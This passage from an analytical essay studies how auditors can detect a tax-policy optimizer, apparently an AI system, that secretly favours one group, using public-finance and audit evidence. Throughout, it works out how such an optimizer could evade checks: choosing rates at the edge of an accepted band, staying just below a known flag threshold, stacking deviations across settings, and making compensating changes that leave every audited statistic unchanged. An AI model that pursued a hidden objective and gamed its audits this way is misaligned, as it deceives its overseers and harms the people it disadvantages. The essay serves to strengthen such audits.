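As the top rate moves away from the revenue peak, the loss in the audited objective grows roughly with the square of the distance, while the transfer to the favored group grows roughly in proportion to it. The first percentage point off the top rate costs about 0.034% of the bracket's revenue. The last point before the lower edge costs about 0.56%, roughly 16 times as much, yet each point lets top earners keep one more cent of an extra dollar. This second-order approximation is rougher at the edges because revenue falls faster above the peak than below it. It gives losses of 3.6% at the lower edge and 5.0% at the upper edge, while the exact losses are 3.2% and 6.3%.

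An auditor who checked the official score instead of the rate would therefore have little evidence to work with. Even a rule that accepted only policies within 1% of the maximum revenue would pass every top rate from about 67% to 78% here. A 3% shortfall would not stand out after the law took effect either, since top incomes often change by more than that from year to year.

### When the true elasticity is at the other end

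The losses are small only because the true elasticity in the example lies well inside the published range. If the revenue-maximizing rate is at one edge and the optimizer chooses the other, the two rates are far apart, and the second-order argument does little to show that the loss is small. The table shows how much of the attainable top-bracket revenue the government loses at four rates, for three possible values of the true elasticity.

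| Top rate | Kept from an extra dollar | Loss if e = 0.12 | Loss if e = 0.25 | Loss if e = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 37.5 cents | 13% | 3% | none |
| 67% | 33 cents | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 73% | 27 cents | 5% | none | 4% |
| 85% | 15 cents | none | 6% | 21% |

The worst case is a rate of 85% when the true elasticity is 0.40. The government then collects about 21% less revenue than it could have, and the policy still passes the audit because an elasticity of 0.12 would justify it. The opposite mistake, a rate of 62.5% when the true elasticity is 0.12, costs the government 13%.

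A rate of 73% loses no more than about 5% anywhere in the elasticity range, so a government that didn't know the elasticity and wanted to avoid a large mistake would have good reason to choose a rate near that. An optimizer that settles at an edge of the range deprives the public of this protection, and the audit can't penalize it for doing so because every rate in the band passes.

The bottom-left and top-right of the table also show that a hidden aim can be harmless by luck. If the true elasticity is 0.40, an optimizer that secretly favors top earners proposes a rate of 62.5%, which maximizes revenue. An honest optimizer that used the more usual 0.25 would collect 4% less revenue.

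### Counting choices near the edge

An auditor can keep records of the chosen rates, since an optimizer that repeatedly lands near the same edge looks suspicious, even though one such rate may mean little. Suppose the auditor reviews ten decisions, each with its own band, and flags the optimizer if six or more of the chosen rates lie in the lowest fifth of their bands.

Whether six is a lot depends on what honest choices look like. The simplest assumption, or null hypothesis, is that an honest optimizer's choices are independent of one another and equally likely to fall anywhere in the band. Each choice then has a 20% chance of landing in the lowest fifth, and the chance of a flag is

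$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{10-k} \approx 0.0064,$$

or about one in 157. All ten would land there about once in ten million times. An auditor who didn't know which edge to watch, and applied the test to both, would double the rate of false alarms to about 1.3%.

Both assumptions in the null hypothesis are doubtful, especially independence. If an optimizer designs ten tax schedules with the same simulator, an error in the simulated elasticity pushes all ten in the same direction. In the extreme case, the ten choices always fall in the same part of their bands, so they contain no more information than one choice, and the chance of a false alarm is 20%. The count works better for institutions such as banks and pension funds, which choose many numbers within permitted ranges, than for a government that sets its top rate once in several years.

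The assumption of even spacing fails because the formula that turns elasticities into rates is curved. The lowest fifth of the range of rates corresponds to elasticities from 0.33 to 0.40, a quarter of the published range, while the highest fifth corresponds to only about 16% of it. If honest optimizers' beliefs were spread evenly over the elasticities, their rates would bunch toward the lower edge, and the chance of a false alarm would rise from 0.6% to 2.1%. Honest beliefs are also unlikely to be spread evenly. For example, ten honest optimizers that read the same survey and settled on an elasticity of 0.25 would all choose a rate of 73%.

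An adversary can also adapt to the count by stopping a fifth of the way in from the lower edge, at about 67%, which is outside the zone that the auditor watches. It has still moved six percentage points from the honest 73%, out of a possible 10.5, so it keeps about 57% of the transfer despite the detector. The government loses only about 1% of the bracket's revenue.

The optimizer could do better if it knew the threshold. The auditor tolerates five choices in the lowest fifth, so the optimizer can go to the edge five times and stop at 67% the other five. If the ten decisions matter equally, it keeps about 79% of the transfer. If some matter more than others, it can go to the edge on the five with the most money at stake.

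Financial auditors use a related test. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US public companies, whose accounts contain many estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, an estimate inside the range of reasonable values ordinarily doesn't count as a misstatement, even if the evidence best supports a different number. But when the differences from the best-supported numbers all increase earnings, the auditor has to consider whether management is biased, even if each estimate is reasonable by itself. The same applies when estimates cluster at one end of their ranges one year and at the other end the next.

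The standard makes evasion harder by comparing each estimate with the best-supported number rather than with the edge of the range. An optimizer that always chose 67% would err in the same direction in all ten choices. If honest errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, ten errors in a given direction would occur about once in a thousand times. To look ordinary, the optimizer would sometimes have to err in the other direction. With seven choices at 67% and three slightly above 73%, it would keep about 40% of the transfer, and an honest optimizer would make at least seven errors in that direction 17% of the time. The test needs an agreed best estimate, though, and there is none for top earners' elasticity. PCAOB also sets no number of one-sided estimates that proves bias. It requires the auditor to evaluate the pattern, which leaves the explanation open.

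### Honest ways to reach an edge

A single decision makes a very weak case for a hidden aim. Suppose, for illustration, that one optimizer in a hundred secretly favors top earners and always picks a value in the lowest fifth of the range, while honest optimizers do so 20% of the time. After seeing one such choice, an auditor should raise the probability of a hidden aim from 1% to about 5%. The probability rises less if honest optimizers pick such values more often, and it doesn't rise if every honest optimizer in the same position would have made the same choice.

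With an elasticity of 0.25, a government that values an extra dollar for a top earner at 37.5 cents of public money would also choose a top tax rate of 62.5%, according to the formula that Diamond and Saez derive in the *Online Appendix* (2011) to their paper on progressive taxation. Unlike an optimizer with a hidden preference, the government has announced its weight, so voters can object to it.

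An optimizer could also reach the upper edge for equally respectable reasons. Piketty and colleagues argue that the labor supply response is the only real limit on top tax rates, and that governments should design the tax system to keep avoidance small. An optimizer built on that argument would use a low elasticity and propose a high rate. So would one whose designers underestimated how much top earners react.

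When proposals compete, honest optimism can even become the norm among adopted policies. Suppose ten teams build simulators in good faith, with elasticities drawn independently and uniformly between 0.12 and 0.40. Each team proposes the rate that maximizes revenue in its own simulator, and the government, which currently has a lower rate, adopts the proposal with the highest revenue forecast. The team with the lowest elasticity wins, because its simulated taxpayers react least to the increase. In about 82% of such contests, the winning rate falls in the highest fifth of the band of rates. An auditor who saw only the adopted policies would find them clustered near the upper edge, though none of the teams had a hidden aim.

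Researchers have had almost the same dispute about public works. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects worth 90 billion dollars. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects and were 28% higher on average. If overestimates and underestimates were equally common, a result this lopsided would almost never occur. Estimates also did not improve over 70 years. The researchers argue that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, and that the best explanation is therefore lying to get projects approved.

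Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reject that inference. They show mathematically that unbiased forecasts can still produce one-sided errors, because projects whose costs are underestimated by chance are more likely to win approval. This is the same effect as the optimizer's curse. To estimate its size, they took 461 investments that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added random errors and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent benefit per unit of cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects overran their estimated costs by about 15% on average. At 50%, the overrun was around 30%, close to what Flyvbjerg and colleagues had observed.

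Selection also weakens the argument based on forecasts' failure to improve. A forecaster whose estimates are right on average has no bias to correct, yet overruns will continue as long as forecasts are noisy and governments use them to choose projects. But Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted an argument for deception without showing that its conclusion is false. Their simulation shows that selection could produce errors of the observed size, but it doesn't measure how much of the actual overrun came from selection. They also acknowledge substantial evidence that deliberate deception occurs.

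A shared political outlook could also push honest choices toward one side. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) identified some economists' leanings from campaign donations and petitions, and trained a program to predict those leanings from the wording of academic papers. They then applied the program to a wider group of economists and compared its predictions with the results that group had published. Economists with more conservative predicted politics tended to report results that favor less government intervention. The predicted elasticity of taxable income is 0.35 higher for the most right-leaning researcher than for the most left-leaning, which lowers the implied top tax rate from 84% to 58%.

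That span is wider than the whole band from the survey's range, but it comes from a line fitted to several subjects at once, including minimum wages and job training. The two rates are points on that line, not the results of two studies. Jelveh and colleagues don't claim that politics causes the difference, since economists who find large responses to taxes might become more conservative as a result. That reverse explanation is less likely, though still possible, because the correlation holds when they predict politics only from the first half of each economist's papers.

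An experiment that might have settled the direction of cause and effect is in dispute. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used data on 71 research teams that had stated their views on immigration policy before they all analyzed the same data on immigration and public opinion. They report that the teams' findings followed their views. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but traced the association to a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 results from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. The correlation in the published estimates matters for the audit even if nobody can explain it, because a developer who takes every elasticity from like-minded researchers could repeatedly end up near the same edge without knowing it.

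The most direct evidence of intent in the public works dispute came from Martin Wachs's interviews with officials, consultants and planners who had worked on US transit projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that planners, engineers and economists told Wachs they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner admitted to repeatedly lowering a project's estimated costs and raising its expected passenger numbers because a local elected official wanted it to go ahead.

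## Tuning several parameters together

The transit planner who lowered a project's forecast cost and raised its forecast passenger count changed two numbers at once. If each changed by 20%, the project would appear to carry 50% more passengers per dollar, though neither forecast might look outlandish on its own. A tax and benefit system contains dozens of such numbers. An audit that checks them one at a time can approve every one and still miss their combined effect, because several rates can fall on the same earnings, small deviations can all push the outcome the same way, and a change in one setting can cancel the visible effect of a change in another.

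### Rates that stack

In England, an employee on a modest wage who earns an extra £100 pays £20 in income tax and £8 in National Insurance, a payroll tax. If her household also receives Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes, its payment then falls by 55% of the remaining £72, or £39.60. She keeps £32.40. Her effective marginal tax rate, the share of extra earnings that she loses through higher taxes and lower benefits together, is

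$$1 - (1 - 0.20 - 0.08)(1 - 0.55) = 67.6\%.$$

These are current rates. The 20% comes from the UK government's *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*, the 8% from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *Tax and NIC rates and bands*, and the 55% from *Universal Credit*, the government's guide for claimants. The guide describes the reduction, known as the taper, as 55p for every £1 earned, but the government applies it to earnings after tax and National Insurance (Lewis, 2024). If it applied the taper to gross earnings, the combined rate would be 83%, the sum of the three. The 67.6% applies only over part of the earnings scale, because the first £12,570 a year is free of income tax, and parents and people with limited capability for work can earn a few hundred pounds a month before the taper starts.

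Someone earning over £125,140 loses 47p of each extra pound to income tax (45p) and National Insurance (2p). A parent on Universal Credit can lose more than that, and an auditor who checked only the top tax rate would miss this.

Stacking also changes how much the government loses when people respond to a tax increase. Suppose every worker has an elasticity of 0.25 and the basic rate of income tax rises slightly on all of their earnings. As in the derivation of the top rate, the government loses $e\,t/(1-t)$ pounds for every pound the increase would raise if nobody responded, where $t$ is now the whole effective marginal rate. The loss is about 10p for a worker who pays income tax and National Insurance but receives no benefit. It is 52p for a worker on Universal Credit, because each pound she stops earning costs the government 67.6p in lost tax and extra benefit. An auditor who looked only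 at the 20% income tax would expect a loss of 6p from both.

An optimizer could use this against a particular group. Suppose the auditor allows income tax up to 22%, National Insurance up to 10% and a taper up to 60%, and the optimizer sets all three to their limits. A worker without benefits keeps 68p of an extra pound instead of 72p, about 6% less. A worker on Universal Credit keeps 27p instead of 32p, 16% less. An optimizer with a hidden objective of keeping low-paid parents from working longer hours would achieve more with all three permitted changes than with any one.

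High stacked rates also arise without any such aim. The Resolution Foundation, a British think tank on living standards, described an overlap between the Universal Credit taper and the withdrawal of Child Benefit, which then began when one parent earned over £50,000. The government had designed the two for different parts of the population, but it left the £50,000 threshold unchanged for a decade while wages rose. The Resolution Foundation expected 50,000 families to lose both benefits at once in the following year. It found that, over a £10,000 stretch of income, there was "basically no point seeking a pay rise" for these families, and it blamed policies that may have made sense in isolation. The Resolution Foundation's *Inconsistent incentives* put the ordinary stack at 69% for basic-rate taxpayers, slightly higher than it is now because National Insurance was then charged at a higher rate.

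In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes budget questions for Congress, has studied the same problem. CBO (2012) defines the effective marginal tax rate as the share of an additional dollar of earnings that is lost to taxes or lower benefits. CBO's *Tax Credits* page gives an average rate of 31% for low- and moderate-income workers in 2016, mostly from federal income and payroll taxes. Rates varied widely around that average. Pomerleau, in *Low and Moderate Income Taxpayers Face High Marginal Tax Rates Too*, reports CBO's finding that nearly 40% of earners below 450% of the federal poverty line faced rates between 30% and 39%, so most faced rates outside that range.

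Whether a US worker faces a high effective marginal tax rate depends on the household, since a childless worker and a parent on the same wage qualify for different credits and benefits. CBO's *Illustrative Examples of Effective Marginal Tax Rates* (2012) therefore works through hypothetical households, including a lone parent of one child, a married couple with two children and a childless single person. An auditor could likewise run sample households through the entire system under an optimizer's proposal, including the benefits that the proposal leaves alone. This is tedious, but it needs no new economics and catches most stacking. Statutory rates are a poor substitute, and the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory, Average, and Effective Marginal Tax Rates* warns that looking at them alone gives limited information even about how simple or fair a tax system is.

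### Deviations that add up

The auditor can use sample households to see how a set of rates affects incentives, but must still judge whether the elasticities behind those rates are plausible. Suppose a proposal sets the top income tax rate, the capital gains rate, the corporate rate, a sales tax and a benefit taper. Each of these five settings has its own formula, which implies an elasticity that the auditor compares with a published estimate and its standard error. The auditor usually accepts any value within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, because an honestly chosen value with normally distributed errors falls in that range 95% of the time.

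For simplicity, assume that the five estimates are independent and that moving any implied elasticity by one standard error sends an extra $1 billion to a favored group. An optimizer with a hidden objective can move each elasticity by 1.96 standard errors in the direction that favors the group and still pass every check. The group then gains $9.8 billion.

Five honest errors would partly cancel, so the standard error of their total is not $5 billion. Variances of independent errors add, which makes it $\sqrt{5}$, or $2.24 billion. The optimizer's total is

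$$\frac{5 \times 1.96}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 4.4$$

standard errors from the published estimates. Honest errors would push the total that far in the favorable direction about once in 170,000 times.

In a joint test, the auditor squares each of the five deviations, measured in standard errors, and adds the squares. For five independent honest deviations, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom and exceeds 11.07 only 5% of the time. The optimizer's sum is $5 \times 1.96^2$, or 19.2, so the proposal fails. But the optimizer can pass by reducing every deviation to 1.49 standard errors, which lowers the sum to 11.07. The favored group then gains $7.4 billion, and the total deviation is still 3.3 of its own standard errors from zero.

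Testing the total effect directly is stricter. The auditor calculates how much the five deviations together transfer to the group and rejects any total beyond 1.96 of its standard errors. This caps the gain at $4.4 billion, with each elasticity 0.88 standard errors from its estimate.

The differences between the tests grow with the number of settings. The table gives the largest total deviation each test passes, in standard errors of the total, again for independent estimates with equal effects.

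| Settings | Separate tests | Joint test | Test on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

An honest optimizer also fails at least one of five separate tests about 23% of the time. An auditor could bring this back to 5% by widening each interval to 2.57 standard errors, but the worst passing total would then rise from 4.4 to 5.7 standard errors. The joint test rejects honest proposals less often than the original five tests and has a smaller worst passing total.

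The reason is easiest to see with two elasticities, plotted on a graph whose axes show how many standard errors each one is from its estimate. Two separate tests accept any point in a square that extends 1.96 from the center along each axis, so its corners are 2.77 from the center. The joint test accepts any point in a circle of radius 2.45, which excludes the corners but extends past the sides. An elasticity 2.4 standard errors from its estimate would therefore pass the joint test if the other matched its estimate exactly. With five elasticities, the square becomes a five-dimensional box and the circle becomes a ball of radius 3.3. In the elasticities' own units, the ball becomes an ellipsoid, stretched along the elasticities that researchers have measured least precisely.

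The test on the total accepts everything between two parallel lines, or two parallel planes in higher dimensions. This region is narrow in one direction and unbounded in the others. An optimizer could push one elasticity ten standard errors up and another ten down, and both would pass if their effects on the total canceled. The test is strong only if the auditor has guessed which total the optimizer is trying to change. An auditor who tests the transfer to top earners will not notice a transfer between two regions. Running the joint test as well limits the shift in any other total to at most 3.3 of its own standard errors.

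### Correlations that auditors seldom know

All of these figures depend on the estimates being independent, but elasticities from the tax literature probably are not. Two studies of the same reform may use the same tax returns, and if both mistake a rise in inequality for a response to tax cuts, both estimates will be biased upward.

Positive correlation makes the corner of the box less suspicious. If every pair among the five estimates has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the total rises from $2.24 billion to $3.87 billion, and the optimizer's $9.8 billion amounts to only 2.5 standard errors. A test on the total would then pass a gain of up to $7.6 billion instead of $4.4 billion. The joint test's ellipsoid also lengthens in the direction where all five deviations move together, so the corner it rejected under independence passes at any common correlation above about 0.18. A mixed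 pattern, with three elasticities 1.96 standard errors too high and two the same distance too low, becomes more suspicious. Its score on the joint test rises from 19 to 37 at a correlation of 0.5.

An auditor who takes the estimates from published papers can rarely calculate these correlations. Cocci and Plagborg-Møller (2021), in *Standard Errors for Calibrated Parameters*, study the same problem for economists who set a model's parameters to match numbers from several sources. Papers normally report a standard error for each estimate, but calculating the correlation between estimates from two different papers requires the data behind both, which may be proprietary. Even with all the data, the sources may be hard to combine, as when one estimate comes from decades of national totals and another from a household survey.

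Cocci and Plagborg-Møller assume the worst-case correlations between the estimates. Whatever the true correlations are, the standard error of a weighted total cannot exceed the weighted sum of the individual standard errors, and it reaches that limit when all the errors are perfectly correlated. An interval built from this limit is at most $\sqrt{p}$ times as wide as it would be under independence, where $p$ is the number of estimates. It is safe for a researcher who wants to avoid false confidence.

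The same caution weakens an audit against an adversary. With five equal effects, the worst-case standard error is $5 billion, so the test on the total passes anything up to $1.96 \times 5 = 9.8$ billion dollars. This is the total at the corner of the box, where every elasticity is at the limit of its range. An auditor who knows nothing about the correlations, and insists on never rejecting honest proposals more than 5% of the time, therefore gains nothing from testing the total instead of the separate elasticities.

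The auditor also doesn't know how small the total's standard error could be. In *Bounds for Standard Errors in Combined Data*, Cha, Sasaki and Tan (2026) derive the smallest value consistent with the individual standard errors. Each estimate contributes its standard error times the size of its effect on the total. If no contribution is larger than the sum of the others, the errors could cancel completely, and the smallest possible standard error is zero. The five equal contributions in the example meet this condition, so the true standard error could be anything from zero to $5 billion, and the optimizer's $9.8 billion might be an ordinary error or an impossible one. If one contribution is larger than all the others together, the errors can't cancel completely. With one contribution of 6 and four of 1, for example, the standard error lies between 2 and 10.

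A little information narrows the interval considerably. An auditor who knows that three of the five estimates come from one country's tax returns and two from an unrelated survey may reasonably treat the two groups as independent. The worst case then has perfect correlation only within each group, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2}$, or $3.6 billion, and limits the transfer to $7.1 billion. Knowing the sign of a correlation can also help, but the auditor must consider how each elasticity affects the total. As Cha and colleagues point out, positively correlated errors cancel when the two estimates push the total in opposite directions.

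None of these methods corrects the standard errors, most of which measure only sampling error. Much of the disagreement about the elasticity of taxable income comes from the choice of method. An auditor who used published standard errors without allowing for this would reject many honest proposals.

### Settings that compensate for each other

An auditor could detect the deviations described so far by measuring them jointly. But an optimizer can also change several settings together so that the audited numbers stay exactly the same.

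An example economy has equal numbers of households earning $15,000, $60,000 and $200,000. The tax has three settings: a rate of 40%, a threshold of $25,000 below which income is tax-free, and a credit of $5,000 that every household receives. The auditor uses elasticities to check the rate, and also checks total revenue. For every three households, one at each income, the government collects $69,000 after paying the credits.

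Now the optimizer raises the threshold to $40,000. This saves the middle and high earners $6,000 each and does nothing for the low earner, who paid no tax anyway. The optimizer recovers the $12,000 by cutting everyone's credit by $4,000.

| Household income | Net tax at first | Higher threshold, smaller credit | Lower threshold, new deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | −$5,000 | −$1,000 | −$5,000 |
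| $60,000 | $9,000 | $7,000 | $11,000 |
| $200,000 | $65,000 | $63,000 | $63,000 |
| Total | $69,000 | $69,000 | $69,000 |

The poorest household has lost a fifth of its income after tax and credit, and each of the others has gained $2,000. The rate is still 40% and revenue is still $69,000. Nobody's marginal rate has changed, since the low earner is still below the threshold and the others are still above it. The audit's elasticities describe responses to marginal rates, so even perfect estimates of them would not help detect this change. The low earner might work more after losing $4,000, but the audit's formula leaves out that kind of response.

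The auditor could respond by also checking the poorest households' income. The optimizer then can't adjust its three settings without changing at least one of the three audited numbers. But suppose it also controls a deduction that only high earners use. Starting again from the first column, it lowers the threshold to $20,000, which costs middle and high earners $2,000 each. It spends the proceeds on a $10,000 deduction for high earners, worth $4,000 at the 40% rate. As the last column of the table shows, all three audited numbers are the same as in the first column, but $2,000 has moved from the middle household to the richest.

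The general rule comes from linear algebra. Let a proposal have $k$ settings and let the auditor check $m$ statistics. For a small change $\delta$ in the settings, the statistics change by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is a table with $m$ rows and $k$ columns that lists how strongly each statistic depends on each setting. A change is invisible if

$$J\delta = 0.$$

When the $m$ statistics carry separate information, this equation has $k - m$ independent solutions. Each is a direction in which the optimizer can move without changing any audited statistic. Some of these directions may not affect who gains, so a hidden objective can use at most $k - m$. If two statistics largely repeat each other, such as total revenue and revenue per household, they count as one and leave an extra direction open. An audit that only requires each statistic to stay within a range gives the optimizer even more room.

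The tax schedules in Zheng and colleagues' simulated economy have seven brackets, so $k = 7$. If an auditor checked only the top rate and total revenue, the six lower rates could still vary in five independent directions, and an optimizer with a hidden objective could use that freedom to favor one group of earners over another.

Governments shift the tax burden in this way openly. According to The Week's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), the UK chancellor kept income tax thresholds frozen and raised the tax rates on income from property and savings by two percentage points from April 2027, to 24%, 44% and 49%. The rates on wages in 2026–27 are 20%, 40% and 45%. A frozen threshold brings in more revenue each year as wages rise, and an audit of the wage rates would detect neither change. Unlike with a hidden objective, landlords and savers could read about the increase in the newspapers the same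 week.

### Checking one setting at a time

An auditor with access to the simulator would miss such combinations by using one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, which means changing each setting in turn while keeping the others fixed. In the three-household economy, the auditor would find that raising the threshold by $15,000 costs $12,000 and that cutting the credit by $4,000 saves $12,000. Both results are correct, and either change alone would have alerted the auditor. But the auditor never tests the two changes together, and so never sees the case in which revenue stays the same and the poorest household pays.

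Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, prove geometrically how inefficient this practice is. They treat each possible combination of settings as a point in a cube, with one dimension for each setting and the starting values at the center. Moving one setting at a time from the center to its limit leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner, so all the tested points lie in the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere takes up about half of the cube in three dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, repeat the argument and add that the real coverage is worse, because the tested points lie only on a cross inside the sphere.

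For the five settings in the earlier example, the sphere would take up about 16% of the space. Volume is not quite the right measure for an audit, though, because if a simulator's output were a sum of separate effects, one test per setting would be enough to predict every corner, however little of the cube the auditor had tested. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis for linear models for this reason. Tax systems are seldom linear over large changes, since thresholds create kinks and stacked rates multiply. An optimizer with a hidden objective also has no reason to choose its proposal at random. It can pick a corner, and in ten dimensions a corner is more than three times as far from the center as the middle of a face.

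The practice is widespread nonetheless. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers with a sensitivity or uncertainty analysis, from 19 fields, and found that 42% failed to explore the space of inputs properly. In *Present challenges in sensitivity analysis*, Saltelli (2016) asks his audience whether one can lie with sensitivity analysis as one can with statistics, and cites the 2010 paper. Habit probably explains most of the failures in the reviewed papers, but an optimizer's developers could present a long list of single-setting tests as evidence of a thorough audit.

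Testing every combination takes a lot of computation. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2017), in *Is it possible to improve existing sample-based algorithm*, note that three inputs have three pairwise interactions, while ten have 45. With separate effects and interactions of every size included, ten inputs have 1,023 terms. Analysts avoid calculating them all by calculating two numbers for each input. The first-order index is the share of the variation in the output that would disappear, on average, if the analyst could fix that input. The total index is the share that would remain if all the other inputs were fixed and that one were left free. If the two are equal, the input acts by itself. A larger total index means that the input's effect depends on other settings, so the auditor knows to look for combinations that include it.

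These indices need thousands of runs in which all the settings vary at once, which is practical for a fast simulator but not for one that must retrain its simulated workers after every change. An auditor using them would also miss the first maneuver in the three-household economy if revenue were the only output. When the rate is fixed and the threshold lies between the low and middle incomes, revenue is the sum of a threshold effect and a credit effect, so neither index would show an interaction. The auditor would have to analyze each group's income as a separate output.

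### Whether simple rules solve the problem

A government could avoid much of this by giving the optimizer fewer settings. With a single rate, the separate, joint and total tests are identical, and auditing that rate leaves no free direction. The optimizer can still choose a rate at the favorable edge of the range, but it has no other rates to combine with it. Cutting seven bracket rates to two, with the same checks on the top rate and revenue, would reduce the free directions from five to none.

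There is some evidence that withdrawal rates stack less in simpler systems. Before Universal Credit, UK claimants faced a separate taper for each benefit. Policy in Practice follows a single parent called Laura through the old rules. Between 16 and 23 hours of work a week, she lost tax credits at 41% and Housing Benefit at 65% of what remained, which made her effective marginal rate 79%. The rate rose to 84% when she began to pay National Insurance, and over an earlier range of hours she had lost benefit pound for pound. Universal Credit replaced the separate tapers with a single one. Under it, a worker who pays both National Insurance and income tax faces a rate of 67.6% and keeps about twice as much of each extra pound as Laura did at 84%.

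But 67.6% is still a high rate, and much of it comes from outside the benefit. A household faces every department's rules at once, so a proposal with one parameter can combine with a tax system that has dozens. The Economics Observatory's *Why do some people in the UK face marginal tax rates* describes families who keep less than 40p of each extra pound, although the top income tax rate is 45%. Limiting the optimizer to one taper would not have prevented the overlap with Child Benefit, which arose because a threshold elsewhere in the system did not change.

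Simple rules can also be crude. A carer who earns more than a set limit loses all of Carer's Allowance, a UK benefit for unpaid carers. LBC's *Budget at a glance* reports a promise in the 2026 Budget to replace this cliff edge with a taper. That would be an improvement, because carers would no longer risk losing the whole payment over a small raise, but those on the taper would face one more rate on top of their others, and auditors would have one more parameter to check.

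Limiting the number of parameters helps most against compensation and accumulated deviations, because both depend directly on how many parameters the optimizer controls. It helps less against stacking, which depends on how many rules apply to the same household. A reasonable compromise would be to let an optimizer add a parameter only if it can show a benefit to the official objective that fewer parameters could not deliver. This test would have allowed the Carer's Allowance taper, but the optimizer would have had to show such a benefit for the $10,000 deduction for high earners.

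## Avoidance, migration and other responses without a benchmark

A simulator with a fixed population contains no figure for how many top earners leave when taxes rise, so an auditor has nothing to compare with a published estimate. Leaving out a response amounts to assuming it is zero. The optimizer then chooses tax rates that would be right only if higher taxes caused nobody to leave.

Suppose the combined top rate is now 50%, and an optimizer using such a simulator proposes 73%. With a Pareto parameter of 1.5 and an ETI of 0.25, revenue from the top bracket rises by 16% in the simulation. If half a percent of real top earners moved abroad for every one percent cut in what they keep, revenue would instead fall by 15%. The proposal still passes the audit, because 73% implies an elasticity of 0.25, near the middle of the survey's range.

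Most published estimates of the ETI also leave out migration, because researchers typically compare the same person's tax returns before and after a reform, and someone who moves abroad usually stops filing. A simulator's ETI can therefore match these estimates even when its revenue forecast is far too high.

### The top rate when people can leave

To include migration in the formula, let $m$ be the migration elasticity, the percentage change in the number of top earners living in the country per one percent change in their disposable income. Besides raising extra revenue and reducing reported income, a small increase $dt$ in the top rate now makes some top earners leave, because it lowers the average top earner's disposable income by $(z_m - z^*)\,dt$.

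Assume for simplicity that top earners pay about the share $t$ of their whole income in tax, so that they keep $(1-t)z_m$. The share who leave is then $m\,(z_m - z^*)\,dt/((1-t)z_m)$, and each of them takes $t\,z_m$ of tax revenue along. At the best rate, the gain from the increase equals the two losses together:

$$z_m - z^* = \frac{t}{1-t}\,\bigl[e\,z_m + m\,(z_m - z^*)\bigr].$$

Dividing by $z_m - z^*$ and solving for $t$ gives

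$$t = \frac{1}{1 + ae + m}.$$

The Pareto parameter multiplies $e$ but not $m$ because people decide how much more to earn based on the tax on the next dollar, but choose where to live by comparing total tax bills. A higher top rate applies to only part of their income, so it raises their average tax rate by less than their marginal rate.

With $a = 1.5$ and $e = 0.25$, the revenue-maximizing rate is 73% without migration. It falls to 62% if the migration elasticity $m$ is 0.25, to 53% if $m$ is 0.5 and to 42% if $m$ is 1. An $m$ of 0.25 is therefore enough to move the rate from the middle of the survey's band to just below its lower edge.

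The assumption that people pay the top rate on their whole income makes the formula's best top rate somewhat too low for moderately high earners. For example, suppose someone earns $1.2 million, the threshold is $400,000, and the average rate on income below it is 30%. If $m$ is 0.5, the best top rate for people like this is about 58%, but the formula gives 53%. The formula is more accurate for people with much higher incomes.

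### Who moves, and from where

*Taxation and migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) surveys about a dozen papers with direct evidence on how migration responds to tax, most of them recent. Their estimates differ enormously. The last column of the table shows the top rate that would follow from each elasticity if it applied to all of a country's top earners, again with an ETI of 0.25.

| Group | Migration elasticity | Top rate if everyone responded this way |
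|---|---|---|
| Danish expatriates who could return to Denmark | 0.02 | 72% |
| Millionaires moving between US states | 0.1 | 68% |
| Top 1% moving between Spanish regions | 0.85 | 45% |
| High-earning foreigners in Denmark | 1.6 | 34% |
| Top 1% in the Swiss canton of Obwalden | 2.0 | 30% |

An auditor could turn these numbers into a range from 0.02 to 2.0, but the range would be nearly useless because it would justify almost any top rate between 30% and 72%. It would also mix groups whose behavior has little in common.

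The estimate of 1.6 comes from unusually good evidence. In 1992, Denmark introduced a special tax for highly paid people arriving from abroad, backdated to June 1991. For up to three years, they paid a flat 30% income tax instead of ordinary rates of up to 68%. To qualify, they had to be in about the top 1% of earners. Kleven and other researchers compared the number of foreigners above this threshold with the number earning slightly less. The two numbers had moved in parallel for ten years, but after the reform the number above the threshold more than doubled relative to the other.

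Even within Denmark, the response varied by industry. The number of eligible foreigners in sports and entertainment rose more than fivefold, largely because of football, while in all other industries it less than doubled. Football players are easy to study because their careers are public. They can also do the same job in almost any country, whereas a surgeon would need a new license and a lawyer might have to learn a new legal system.

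Part of the gap between the migration elasticities of foreigners and Danes comes from the different sizes of the two groups. If a tax cut attracts 100 foreigners to a country that already has 1,000 at that income, their number rises by 10%. If it also brings home 100 citizens, and the country already has 50,000 at that income, their number rises by 0.2%. The elasticity for foreigners is then 50 times the elasticity for citizens, even though the same number of people moved in each group.

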